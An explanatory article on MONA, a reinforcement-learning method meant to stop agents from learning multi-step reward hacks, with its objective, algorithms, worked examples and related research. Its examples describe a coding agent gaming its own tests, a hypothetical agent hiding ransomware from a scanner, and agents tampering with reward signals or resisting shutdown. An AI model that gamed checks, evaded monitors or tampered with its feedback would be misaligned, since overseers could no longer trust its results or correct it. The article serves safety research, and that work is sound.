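# Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA): how the training method works

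## Reward hacking that takes several steps

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a way to train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that action, and part of that reward is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a team, a reward model (a program that has learned to predict human ratings) or another AI system. The method is meant to stop agents from learning plans that earn high reward over several steps in ways the overseer would reject, including plans whose fault the overseer could not detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues set out the method in *MONA*, which Google DeepMind released on 22 January 2025, and presented the paper that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

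### How training on later rewards produces planning

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in a loop. It starts in some *state*, such as a position on a board or the text of a conversation so far, and chooses an *action*. The environment responds with a new state, and the agent receives a number called a *reward*. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. A run from the first state to the end of the task is an *episode*. In training, the agent runs through many episodes, and the policy is adjusted to make actions that scored well more probable.

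A great deal depends on what "scored well" means. Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL from here on) scores an action by its *return*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Designers often *discount* the later rewards, which means multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, the discounted return from that step is

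$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts for 8.1 now. The *value* of a state is the expected return if a given policy acts from that state onward. A state can have a high value even if the agent has not yet earned any reward, just as a strong chess position is valuable before anyone has won.

In a toy example, an agent can either pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the episode, or fetch a key worth nothing and use it on the next step to open a chest worth 10. The coin has the higher immediate reward, 1 against 0, but with the same discount the key has the higher return, 9 against 1. Early in training, the agent opens the chest only by luck. Receiving the 10 makes it more likely to open the chest whenever it holds the key, so holding the key acquires a high value, which in turn makes the agent more likely to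 fetch the key. In a longer task, credit spreads further back in the same way, one decision at a time.

Passing value backwards like this is called dynamic programming. The training procedure itself favours actions that set up later gains, so nobody has to build a planner into the agent. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the result "foresight-via-optimization" and say that most of the power of reinforcement learning normally comes from it. But the procedure works equally well whether or not the designer wanted the chest opened.

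### One step or several

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. It arises because a reward is usually an imperfect statement of what the designer wants, and training reinforces behaviour that earns reward even when the designer doesn't want it. The term covers only behaviour that the reward reinforced. A model might also behave badly because of dispositions it had before training or acquired as a side effect. MONA co-author David Lindner agreed in an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025) that the method is mostly not about those.

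The paper classifies reward hacks by the number of steps they need. A step is one action by the agent, and it ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it can use to choose its next action. One turn of a dialogue is a step, and so is one request to a web server. A model may write thousands of words in a single turn, and they count as one step if no reward or response arrives while it is writing.

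A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns high reward without any preparation or follow-up. In sycophancy, for example, a chatbot gives a wrong answer that the user will like, and the user clicks the thumbs-up.

A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps to get the high return, and no single step is enough. In his interview with Filan, Lindner gives the example of a coding agent that writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded when the program passes. Suppose the task is to count certain items in a list. The agent writes a test with an empty list, for which the correct answer is zero, and then a program that always returns zero. The hack needs both steps, because the test is correct and would have done little harm if followed by a program that really counted the items, and the fake program would have failed any decent set of tests. A follow-up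 study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), similarly describes such strategies as a series of individually innocuous steps, and adds the example of an agent that delays its exploit until it has accumulated what it needs.

Whether a hack counts as single-step or multi-step also depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between steps. If the coding agent had written its test and its program in one response, with one reward at the end, the same trick would have been a single-step hack. MONA removes the incentive only for hacks that cross a boundary between steps, so the placement of the boundaries affects which hacks it can discourage.

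### The limits of patching

Developers usually patch reward hacking after they notice it. They work out which part of the reward encouraged the bad behaviour, then change the reward or retrain the reward model so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. The MONA paper does not object to this approach for the systems of early 2025, and it recommends trying better monitoring before using MONA.

The paper, however, lists four assumptions behind patching. The overseer must be able to tell that a run was bad. The designers must be able to write a correction that removes the problem without ruining the agent. They must be able to switch the agent off and replace it with the corrected one, which could be difficult if the agent handles a complicated task in real time or has reasons to resist. All of this must happen before the behaviour does serious damage. The other assumptions depend on the first,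 because the designers can't correct a fault that nobody has noticed. Lindner described the problem to Filan as preventing bad behaviour "even if we don't notice it".

Better detection may not solve the problem, because penalizing an agent for detected hacks can teach it to hide them. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A company trains an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent discovers that it can email ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nobody anticipated this, but an ordinary scanner on outgoing code catches it. The designers then add a penalty to the reward whenever the scanner detects malicious code. An agent trained on returns can avoid the penalty by giving up the attacks or by compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Compression preserves the income, so if the agent is capable enough to find that option,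 the penalty produces a hack that is harder to detect than the original.

The case is invented, and a real company would have more than one scanner, but the mechanism is a fair inference from how ordinary RL works. Compressing the code earns no immediate reward, but training reinforces it because it leads to money later. If an alarm feeds into the reward, training also optimises against the alarm.

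### Why longer plans are harder to judge

In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences of them, and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous, though they do not claim that such hacks are harmless. If both assumptions hold, an agent that commits only single-step hacks is an improvement, even though it still hacks.

Part of the case for the first assumption is that an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer with one action than with ten. If an agent had 20 options at each step, there would be 20 one-step plans and about ten trillion ten-step plans. An overseer who checks the 20 carefully may well find the bad ones. With ten trillion, the overseer has to rely on the reward to separate good plans from bad, even though the reward itself may be wrong.

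An agent that acts over several steps can also interfere with its own evaluation. It can tamper with a sensor or the reward signal early on, then take actions that earn high reward because of the tampering. By then, the instrument that should have exposed the problem falsely shows that nothing is wrong. The coding agent does a mild version of this when it writes the test later used to grade its work.

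The third reason is that an agent taking many steps can move into situations that no human has experienced. Lindner told Filan that the first steps might look a little odd but not terrible, and then the agent might suddenly be in a situation the overseers do not understand at all. They are then likely to trust the numerical reward more and their own understanding less, just when a flaw in the reward would do the most harm.

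The argument for the second assumption, about danger, is mainly about scale. The designer can choose steps small enough that each has limited effects, while a chain of them can have large effects. Farquhar and colleagues add that rewards for distant outcomes strengthen the incentive to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources or influence, which help with almost any aim. They expect a single-step hack to result more often in useless behaviour, which is a milder failure.

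Nobody has measured the quantities in these arguments. When Filan asked how much of future reward hacking would be single-step, Lindner said he was significantly more worried about multi-step hacking but found the amount hard to state. Filan's reservation was that some ways of corrupting oversight, such as sycophancy, take hardly any time. The counting argument is also limited because it compares one step with ten steps of the same size. If a designer lengthens a step from one minute to one day, the agent regains most of the options that the single-step restriction removed.

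### Move 37

A plan that experts cannot follow may still be very good. The standard example comes from AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, its developers first trained it on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was one whose probability Google DeepMind puts at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

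An overseer who approved only of moves that made sense to them might have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low rating. The MONA paper acknowledges this and says the move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to find with its method.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks Move 37 is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought hard about it rather than laughing it off. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to see something in it, so Filan suspects that a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. He finds better examples in the openings, where Go programs have overturned settled human theory with moves that look bad until one plays them forward about ten moves. Lee also won the fourth game with the help of a move to which Google DeepMind assigns the same 1 in 10,000 probability,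 so a move can be improbable without being beyond human understanding. Still, Filan's opening moves support the point that Move 37 was meant to make, so the concession stands.

It was safe to let AlphaGo play moves that nobody understood because it was rewarded for winning under the rules of Go, which was exactly what its designers wanted, and it could get that reward only by winning. A spectator could trust the result without following any of the moves. By contrast, if the money-making agent does something baffling and the bank balance rises a hundred steps later, the plan may have been brilliant business or fraud. An overseer who cannot follow the plan cannot tell which, because the balance is the same in both cases. Opaque strategies are therefore tolerable when the reward is correctly specified, but when it is not, training on returns will find fraudulent strategies as readily as brilliant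 ones.

### The exchange

One response is to improve the overseer's ability to evaluate, which researchers call scalable oversight. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to widening a spotlight at night, since people can judge what an agent does only inside the lit area. MONA leaves the overseer's ability as it is and removes the training incentive to act beyond what the overseer can judge. Any foresight the agent has comes through the reward rather than from optimization. The overseer judges in advance which actions look useful for the future, and if the overseer can't see how a plan is useful, its early steps get no extra reward.

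A designer who uses MONA gives up excellent plans that the overseer can't understand. Filan gave the example of an agent with a strange business plan that would succeed, but a sceptical overseer marks it down and the business does worse. Farquhar and his co-authors think the trade is worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems, a judgment that depends on how far anyone will be able to trust such systems' rewards.

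Under this restriction, an agent can still follow plans its overseer would not have thought of, because recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. Lindner told Filan that he regularly reads research proposals he would never have come up with and immediately sees that someone should carry them out. An agent could propose something new and explain why it would work, or apply a familiar strategy at a speed and scale that no human could manage. It would still have an incentive to make each step look as good as possible to the overseer, by any means available within that step.

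## The objective and the training procedure

Farquhar and colleagues derive MONA from the ordinary reinforcement learning objective by replacing the term for rewards after the current step with the overseer's forecast. This requires only a small change to the training program.

### Three objectives

An objective specifies which action the policy should take in each state. For ordinary RL it is

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big(r(s_i, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_{i+1})\big]\Big)$$

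Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $a$ is any action available in that state, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the policy takes. $\operatorname{argmax}_a$ gives the action for which the sum that follows is largest. The first term of the sum, $r(s_i, a)$, is the immediate reward for the action. The second is the value $v$ of the next state, $s_{i+1}$, multiplied by the discount $\gamma$. The next state and the agent's later actions are uncertain, so $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the possibilities.

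Myopic optimization drops the value term:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; r(s_i, a)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the ordinary objective gives the same result. In the toy task with the coin, the key and the chest, an agent trained this way takes the coin, because the coin gives an immediate reward of 1 and the key gives none. This doesn't change however many times the agent opens the chest during training, because the chest's reward of 10 never counts towards fetching the key.

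An agent trained myopically can still behave coherently over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which developers train to predict one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and which nevertheless produce whole paragraphs that hang together. For some tasks that may be good enough, and the designer can stop there. Where it isn't, the agent needs some reason to fetch keys, and MONA supplies one through the reward:

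$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\Big)$$

The *instantaneous reward*, $r^I$, scores what the step itself achieved. The *non-myopic approval*, $r^A$, is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without observing what followed. Suppose the overseer knows about the chest and expects the agent to open it on the next step. Fetching the key then gets an approval of 9, the chest's reward of 10 discounted by one step. Taking the coin ends the episode, so its approval is 0. The totals are 9 for the key and 1 for the coin, so the agent learns to fetch the key. If the overseer doesn't know what the key is for, both approvals are 0 and the agent takes the coin.

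Like the ordinary objective, the MONA objective adds a term for the future to the immediate reward, but this term is the overseer's approval instead of the rewards the agent later collects. The two terms could in principle be equal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA also finds a best policy. A real overseer's forecasts will be less accurate than this, which will limit the agent's foresight.

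### What the approval measures

Farquhar and colleagues define approval in two slightly different ways. Let $V(s)$ be the overseer's forecast of the rewards still to come from state $s$, including any discounting. In the main text, approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's prospects, $V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i)$. In the proofs, it is the value of the state that the action leads to, $V(s_{i+1})$.

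Measuring approval as an improvement doesn't change which action scores highest, because the subtracted term, $V(s_i)$, depends only on the agent's current state and so lowers the score of every action there by the same amount. Before the agent moved, the overseer would have put its prospects at 9, because the agent could still reach the chest. Measured as improvements, the approvals are therefore 0 for fetching the key and −9 for taking the coin. Adding the coin's own reward of 1 gives totals of 0 and −8 instead of 9 and 1, so the key still leads by 8.

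That amount varies from one state to another. This variation would matter if training added up approvals over an episode, because an agent could then collect the approval for a promising state repeatedly by staying in it. MONA never adds the scores of different steps, so the designer can use whichever version the overseer finds easier to give.

Approval has to be on the same scale as reward, because the objective adds $r^I$ and $r^A$. An overseer who rated usefulness from 0 to 1 could give the key at most 1, which would only tie it with the coin.

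In many tasks, the two parts of the reward are rarely both nonzero at the same step. Lindner told Filan that $r^I$ mostly depends on outcomes and is often zero at intermediate steps, because the agent has not achieved anything yet. At those steps, the approval is the whole reward. At the final step, there is nothing left to forecast, so the approval can be zero.

A designer also doesn't have to separate the reward $r^I$ from the approval. The training procedure uses only their sum, so a single score can serve for both, and moving 0.2 from one to the other would not change what the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues used a single score in their experiments with language models. When their coding agent wrote tests, for example, it received a rating for whether the tests were valid and correct. They regard that rating as approval, since good tests matter only for the code that comes later,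 but the program handled it as an ordinary reward for the step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* leaves $r^I$ out of the objective and uses approval alone.

The distinction between measurements and forecasts is still useful when designing a reward. The overseer can immediately measure whether code passes its tests, so that measurement belongs in $r^I$. A rating of the tests is a forecast, unless someone calculates it from how well the later code did.

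### The tabular algorithm

Farquhar and colleagues published two versions of the training procedure. The simpler one is for small problems whose rules are fully known. There, a program can work out the best action in every state without any trial and error, using a method known as value iteration. It keeps a table with one value for each state and fills it in by repeating the update

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

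The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the entry on the left, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The program starts from the end of the episode, where all later values are zero, and works backwards. Each update adds one more future step to the calculation. Once there have been as many updates as steps in the episode, the table covers the whole episode, and the resulting policy is the one ordinary RL aims for.

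The MONA version needs an approval for each action in each state and then stops after one update:

1. Add the approval to the reward of each action in each state.
2. Set all later values, $V_{t+1}(s')$, to zero.
3. Run the update once.
4. In each state, choose the action that gave the maximum.

Because the later values are zero, the update compares actions only by $r^I + r^A$, which is the MONA objective. In the coin task, a second update would carry the chest's reward of 10 back to the key. Farquhar and colleagues also tried using more than one update but fewer than the full episode would need, which gives the agent a longer horizon.

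The MONA paper uses this version in Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. Delivering a box adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The approval comes from a stand-in for an overseer, the value function of a computed policy that does the task as intended. A state from which that policy needs $n$ more steps is therefore worth $1 - 0.01n$. An action that brings the agent one step closer to finishing gets 0.01 more approval than one that leaves the number of remaining steps unchanged.

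This small difference is enough, because the maximum in the update picks the better action however narrow its lead. Without the penalty per step, and with no discounting, every state from which the agent could still deliver the box in time would be worth exactly 1. The approval would then be the same whether the agent made progress or wandered about. To guide the agent, the approval therefore has to distinguish between the actions available at each step, not just forecast eventual success.

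### The policy-gradient algorithm

Nobody can write a table of all the states that a conversation or a computer program might reach. For such tasks the policy is a neural network, and developers usually train it by a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the network after each batch of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues adapt this method by editing the training data between the collection of episodes and the update:

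1. The agent plays whole episodes with its current policy, and the program stores the state, action and reward at each step.
2. The program cuts each episode into sub-episodes of a single step.
3. It adds the approval to each step's reward, unless the reward already includes it.
4. It runs the usual policy-gradient update on the result.

The cut in step 2 makes the training myopic. To see how, it helps to look at the update itself. Let $\theta$ be the network's adjustable numbers, and let $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the network gives to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that this action becomes more probable. In ordinary RL, the program multiplies it by the return from that step, often called the *return-to-go* in this setting. With $T$ as the last step of the episode,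 the result is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big)$$

Farquhar and colleagues do not print the corresponding expression for MONA, but it follows from the cut. A sub-episode of one step has only one reward, so its return-to-go is that reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(r^I_i + r^A_i\big)$$

The multiplier no longer includes later rewards, so the luck and skill of later steps don't affect it. For example, in ordinary RL the score for writing a good set of tests depends on how well the agent then writes the code, whereas in MONA it stays the same however the code turns out, as long as the overseer would rate the tests the same way.

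Most programs also subtract a *baseline* from the multiplier. The baseline is a prediction, made from the state alone, of the multiplier's average value. Subtracting it makes training steadier, because the program then raises the probability of actions that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. A second network usually learns the baseline. In ordinary RL this network must predict the whole return-to-go, including the effects of anything the agent may do later, while in MONA it needs to predict only the average of $r^I + r^A$ at the current step. If the overseer measures approval as an improvement over the current state instead of as the value of the next state, the baseline changes by the same amount, which cancels the difference.

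Two implementation mistakes can undo the cut. The first is treating it as an episode that broke off early. Some programs estimate the missing rewards in that case by adding the baseline's prediction for the next state, which would again give each action credit for the rewards after it. The cut therefore has to count as a real end of the episode. The second mistake is attaching rewards to the wrong steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes a version that collects data from four copies of the environment at once and repacks it into sub-episodes. Its code includes a test that every reward stays attached to the right step, because shifting the rewards by one position would train each action on the reward for an adjacent step.

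For Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues released code for a tabular version and a policy-gradient version, which uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the published settings keep $\gamma$ at 1, so the program would count later rewards in full if it received them. The myopia comes entirely from cutting the episode. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 in an uncut episode should have the same effect on the multiplier, and the overseer could still look as far ahead as before, because the approval is part of the current reward.

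The experiments with language models used the same procedure on a larger scale. The policy was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and a separate language model estimated values. Farquhar and colleagues report the batch size and learning rates but keep other training details private, so outsiders can check the algorithm directly only in the small grid world.

### What training leaves unchanged

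MONA splits an episode into separate steps for training only after the agent has finished it. The agent still writes its tests, sees them in the next prompt and then writes its code. It therefore trains on step 2 in the states that step 1 produced, and those states get better as step 1 improves.

Lindner told Filan that in some of the experiments, MONA made it easier to discover good first steps, and reinforcing those steps led the agent to explore more from the states that followed. He thought this could reduce the amount of data needed for training, but he did not consider the question of efficiency settled.

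The same network chooses the actions at every step. In the coding example, one language model writes both the tests and the program, with a different prompt for each. An update for one step changes weights that the network uses at every other step, so training on code may alter the tests somewhat. The objective does not reward such a change, but it does not prevent it, because MONA determines the score each action receives but not how the network generalises from those scores.

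### An invented example with two steps

The following example illustrates the effect of the cut with invented numbers and a task that resembles the paper's coding experiment. In step 1, the agent writes tests for a program. It can write broad tests, which cover many kinds of input, or trivial ones, which almost any program would pass. The overseer gives broad tests an approval of 0.8 and trivial tests 0.6, because the trivial ones are correct but look slightly inadequate. The program hasn't been written yet, so $r^I$ is 0 for both. In step 2, the agent writes the program, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the program passes. It earns 0.6 with the broad tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones. Step 2 has no approval because it is the last step, and there is no discounting.

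| Tests written in step 1 | Approval in step 1 | Reward in step 2 | Step 1 multiplier, ordinary RL | Step 1 multiplier, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL favours trivial tests by 1.6 to 1.4, because the easier marks in step 2 outweigh the overseer's preference for broad tests. MONA favours broad tests by 0.8 to 0.6. Both methods receive the same rewards and differ only in which ones count towards the choice of tests.

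Suppose the agent starts out writing each kind of test half the time. For step 1, an accurate baseline is then 1.5 in ordinary RL and 0.7 in MONA. Subtracting it gives trivial tests +0.1 and broad tests −0.1 in ordinary RL, and the reverse in MONA. If a designer mistakenly used ordinary RL's baseline of 1.5 in MONA, broad tests would score −0.7 and trivial tests −0.9. The updates would still point in the right direction on average, because the error is the same for both actions, but individual updates would be much noisier.

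Step 2 is the last step, so the return-to-go equals the immediate reward, 0.6 or 1.0, and the methods train this step in the same way. But the situations in which the agent practises it differ. As ordinary RL shifts the agent towards trivial tests, the agent spends more and more of its training writing programs that only have to pass those tests.

Ordinary RL would also prefer broad tests if the designer discounted future reward strongly enough or gave the approval enough weight. In this example, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trivial tests still score higher, at 1.5 to 1.34. Without discounting, the designer would have to multiply the approval by more than 2. Choosing either number correctly requires knowing how much reward the hack earns, which a designer who has not noticed the hack cannot know. In their actual coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave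 the reward for tests only a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. With that weight in the example, ordinary RL would prefer trivial tests by 1.06 to 0.68. MONA would still prefer broad ones, by 0.08 to 0.06, because multiplying both scores by the same factor does not change their order.

The agent that MONA trains gets a total reward of 1.4, while the agent that writes trivial tests gets 1.6, so comparing their training rewards would favor the trivial tests. Whether MONA trains the better behavior depends on the overseer's ranking. If the overseer had given 0.8 to the trivial tests and 0.6 to the broad ones, MONA would have trained the agent to write trivial tests. If the approvals had been equal, it would have pushed the agent toward neither.

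## How the method differs from other ways of training on rewards

Two separate design choices determine what an agent learns from its rewards. The first is what feedback each step receives, for instance whether a coding agent gets a score for its tests or only for the finished program. The second is whether training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked whether MONA simply meant giving feedback on the process and none on the outcome. A co-author replied that it also meant not passing rewards back to earlier steps, which he called a "semi-orthogonal axis", because a designer can give feedback on every step and still pass rewards back.

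### Four combinations

The invented coding example illustrates all four combinations. In step 1, broad tests receive an approval of 0.8 and trivial tests receive 0.6. In step 2, the program receives 0.6 if the tests were broad and 1.0 if they were trivial. The table shows the score each method gives to the choice of tests.

| Method | Feedback on the tests | Later reward passed back | Score for broad tests | Score for trivial tests |
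|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | None | Yes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Plain myopic training | None | No | 0 | 0 |
| Step-level rewards with full returns | Approval | Yes | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| MONA | Approval | No | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Outcome RL rewards the agent's tests only according to how well the program does on them, so it trains the agent to write trivial ones. Plain myopic training optimizes each step separately but adds no approval, so the agent gets no reward for its tests. The agent still learns to write programs that pass, but its tests don't change, apart from side effects of the training in step 2.

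Adding approval to outcome RL reduces the lead of the trivial tests from 0.4 to 0.2, so training still favours them. Suppose the overseer scores the honest action higher by $d$ (0.2 in the example), and the hack earns $g$ more in later steps (0.4 in the example). Without discounting, training on full returns favours the honest action only if $d > g$, so the overseer has to disapprove more strongly of hacks that earn more. MONA favours the honest action whenever $d > 0$.

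With full returns, it also matters how the overseer measures approval. If approval is the improvement in the agent's prospects, $V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j)$, the approvals from step $i$ to the last step $T$ add up to

$$\sum_{j=i}^{T}\big(V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j)\big) = V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_i) = -V(s_i)$$

The forecasts in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, and the forecast after the last step is 0 because no rewards remain. The remaining forecast term, $-V(s_i)$, is the same whatever the agent does at step $i$. An agent trained on the sum therefore has the same preferences as one trained with outcome RL, and the trivial tests again score 0.4 higher, as if the overseer had given no approval. In MONA, the same approvals keep their full effect because the program never adds them up.

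Comparing MONA only with outcome RL would be misleading, because the two differ both in the feedback they use and in whether later rewards pass back to earlier actions. The main experiments in the MONA paper avoid this problem by giving both methods the same feedback and changing only whether rewards pass back.

### Process supervision

People have used the term *process supervision* for the methods in both of the lower rows of the table. David Lindner told Filan that some people originally meant exactly what MONA does. The term later shifted towards feedback on each step without the myopia, and he said that people training reasoning models now typically reward individual steps and optimise the sum of those rewards. According to the MONA paper, an agent trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, so it can still learn a hack whose steps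 all look acceptable.

The objection does not apply to one of the studies that the paper cites for process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, which it solved in written steps. They used expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that samples many outputs, keeps the best ones and trains the model to reproduce them. They tried three ways of choosing what to keep:

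- Final-answer RL kept whole solutions that ended in the right answer.
- ORM-RL sampled 96 whole solutions and kept the one that an *outcome reward model* scored highest. This model had learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right.
- PRM-RL sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that a *process reward model* scored highest, and continued from there for up to 15 steps. This model had learned from human annotators to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

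PRM-RL treats each step as a separate episode, so, like MONA, it does not pass rewards back to earlier steps.

Its feedback is different, though. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, including any step the model would have to undo to reach the solution. That requires a little foresight, but a correct step that is useless still gets full marks. In the coding example, this standard would rate broad and trivial tests about equally. Lindner thought that an agent trained myopically on correctness alone would keep its initial habits, which he did not expect to include writing trivial tests. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. A short horizon removes the reward for preparing a hack, but the approval still has to rate better actions more highly.

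The maths results do not isolate the effect of the horizon. Uesato and colleagues measured how often solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. For a model that had seen only five worked examples and then trained on final answers, the rate was 12.4%, even after an outcome reward model had picked the best of 96 attempts. Switching to ORM-RL lowered the rate to 5.5%. Among models that had first learned from human-written solutions, PRM-RL reached 3.8% and ORM-RL 3.4%, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. Their final-answer error rates were also close, at 12.9% and 12.7%. PRM-RL, the myopic method, thus did about as well as ORM-RL, which selected whole solutions, but the two also used different reward models. A model solving a fixed maths problem also cannot change how it will be graded, so the experiment could not have shown the kind of hack that MONA is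 meant to prevent.

Later research has focused more on the feedback than on the horizon. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model combines reasoning with document searches in its steps, so it receives a response from outside before it continues. A reward model writes out its reasons and then judges whether each step is logically valid and supported by the documents. These judgments guide a tree search, which supplies the comparisons for training. A tree search normally rates an early branch by what comes after it. If PRO-Step does this, it belongs with the methods that use step-level rewards and full returns, however carefully the reward model judges each step.

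The same is probably true of *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025), which trains with PPO and gives a reward after every reasoning step instead of one at the end of the response. PPO normally counts later rewards towards earlier actions, even when rewards are more frequent. Many step-level rewards are also based on outcomes. For example, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes scoring a step without human labels by having the model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how often it gets the right answer.

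Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common kind of training, is closer to MONA. People compare a chatbot's replies, and developers train the chatbot on a reward model that predicts those people's preferences. Developers typically optimise a single reply at a time, which Lindner told Filan is "kind of MONA already". The difference would show in longer tasks, where a developer could let an agent work for a day and grade the result or, as in MONA, stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach is good.

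### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea of training an agent on a judgment of its actions instead of their results is older than language-model agents. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess it would play the move that the overseer would rate best, even if another move was stronger. Its own ability therefore helps it only as far as the overseer can recognise the resulting actions as good.

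Farquhar and colleagues say that their approval is similar to the target in Christiano's proposal, and they turn it into something that can be trained and tested. His proposal specifies how an agent makes decisions, whereas MONA specifies how to train one. A MONA agent does not need to contain an estimate of its overseer's ratings, and its training can include an instantaneous reward that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as whether a program runs. Because MONA works only through training, it cannot guarantee that the trained agent chooses actions to gain approval.

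Christiano's idea reached MONA partly through Jonathan Uesato, who worked on both process supervision and a related method called decoupled approval. It also spread through a series of essays. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, credits Christiano and Uesato with whatever is new in it. Ought was building an AI research assistant, and the essay recommends splitting long tasks into short ones that people understand and can supervise directly. One of its examples is a system that advises on business decisions. A developer could train it on the returns from its advice, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has AI tools for examining them. This supervisor's role is much like that of MONA's overseer. For Ought, however, much of the safety comes from splitting the tasks, which limits how much a system does in any one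 place that people can't inspect.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a version without that limit, which he said came mainly from Christiano. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, misunderstood it at first, then explained it in a July 2023 essay now called *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He had objected to the word "process" because, if an AI thinks for hours and then prints a proposal, the proposal is itself the outcome of a process nobody has seen. Calling its evaluation process-based struck him as "almost a shell game".

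What made the scheme work, he concluded, was the point at which training stops assigning credit:

1. The AI thinks in isolation, without access to the internet or to people, and proposes a step in the real world.
2. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseers pause and judge how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out.
3. They use that judgment to update only what the AI did since its previous step.

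No training signal passes through a period in which the AI acted on the world and the consequences played out. If the AI accidentally gained some influence in one step, and a later step went better because of it, training would not reinforce the earlier step. MONA blocks the training signal between sub-episodes in the same way. The two schemes differ in some details. MONA does not require isolation and can add an instantaneous reward, while the version Byrnes describes trains only on the judgments in step 2.

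When the MONA paper appeared, Byrnes commented on the accompanying blog post to ask whether its idea was the same as the one in his essay. A co-author confirmed that it was and traced the idea to Christiano and Uesato. He had forgotten Byrnes's essay when the paper was published and came across it again the next day. He wrote that the paper aimed to state the idea more rigorously, separate it from other things called process supervision, and show its benefits in experiments. Byrnes has since added the name MONA to his essay's title.

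He was more sceptical of the idea than the MONA paper is. He accepted that it deals with the gradual reinforcement of behaviour nobody has noticed. But he expected that once AI systems became powerful enough to be dangerous, an AI trained this way would be far less capable, perhaps unable to do anything significant. He based this forecast on his view that dangerously powerful systems would learn somewhat as human brains do, and said it might not apply to language models.

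### Other uses of approval

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and others proposed in 2020, addresses the problem of agents tampering with their own feedback. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. If an action inflated the next rating and that rating applied to the same action, training would reinforce the tampering. With decoupling, the inflated rating applies to the independently drawn action, which is no more likely than usual to involve tampering, so tampering gains no systematic advantage.

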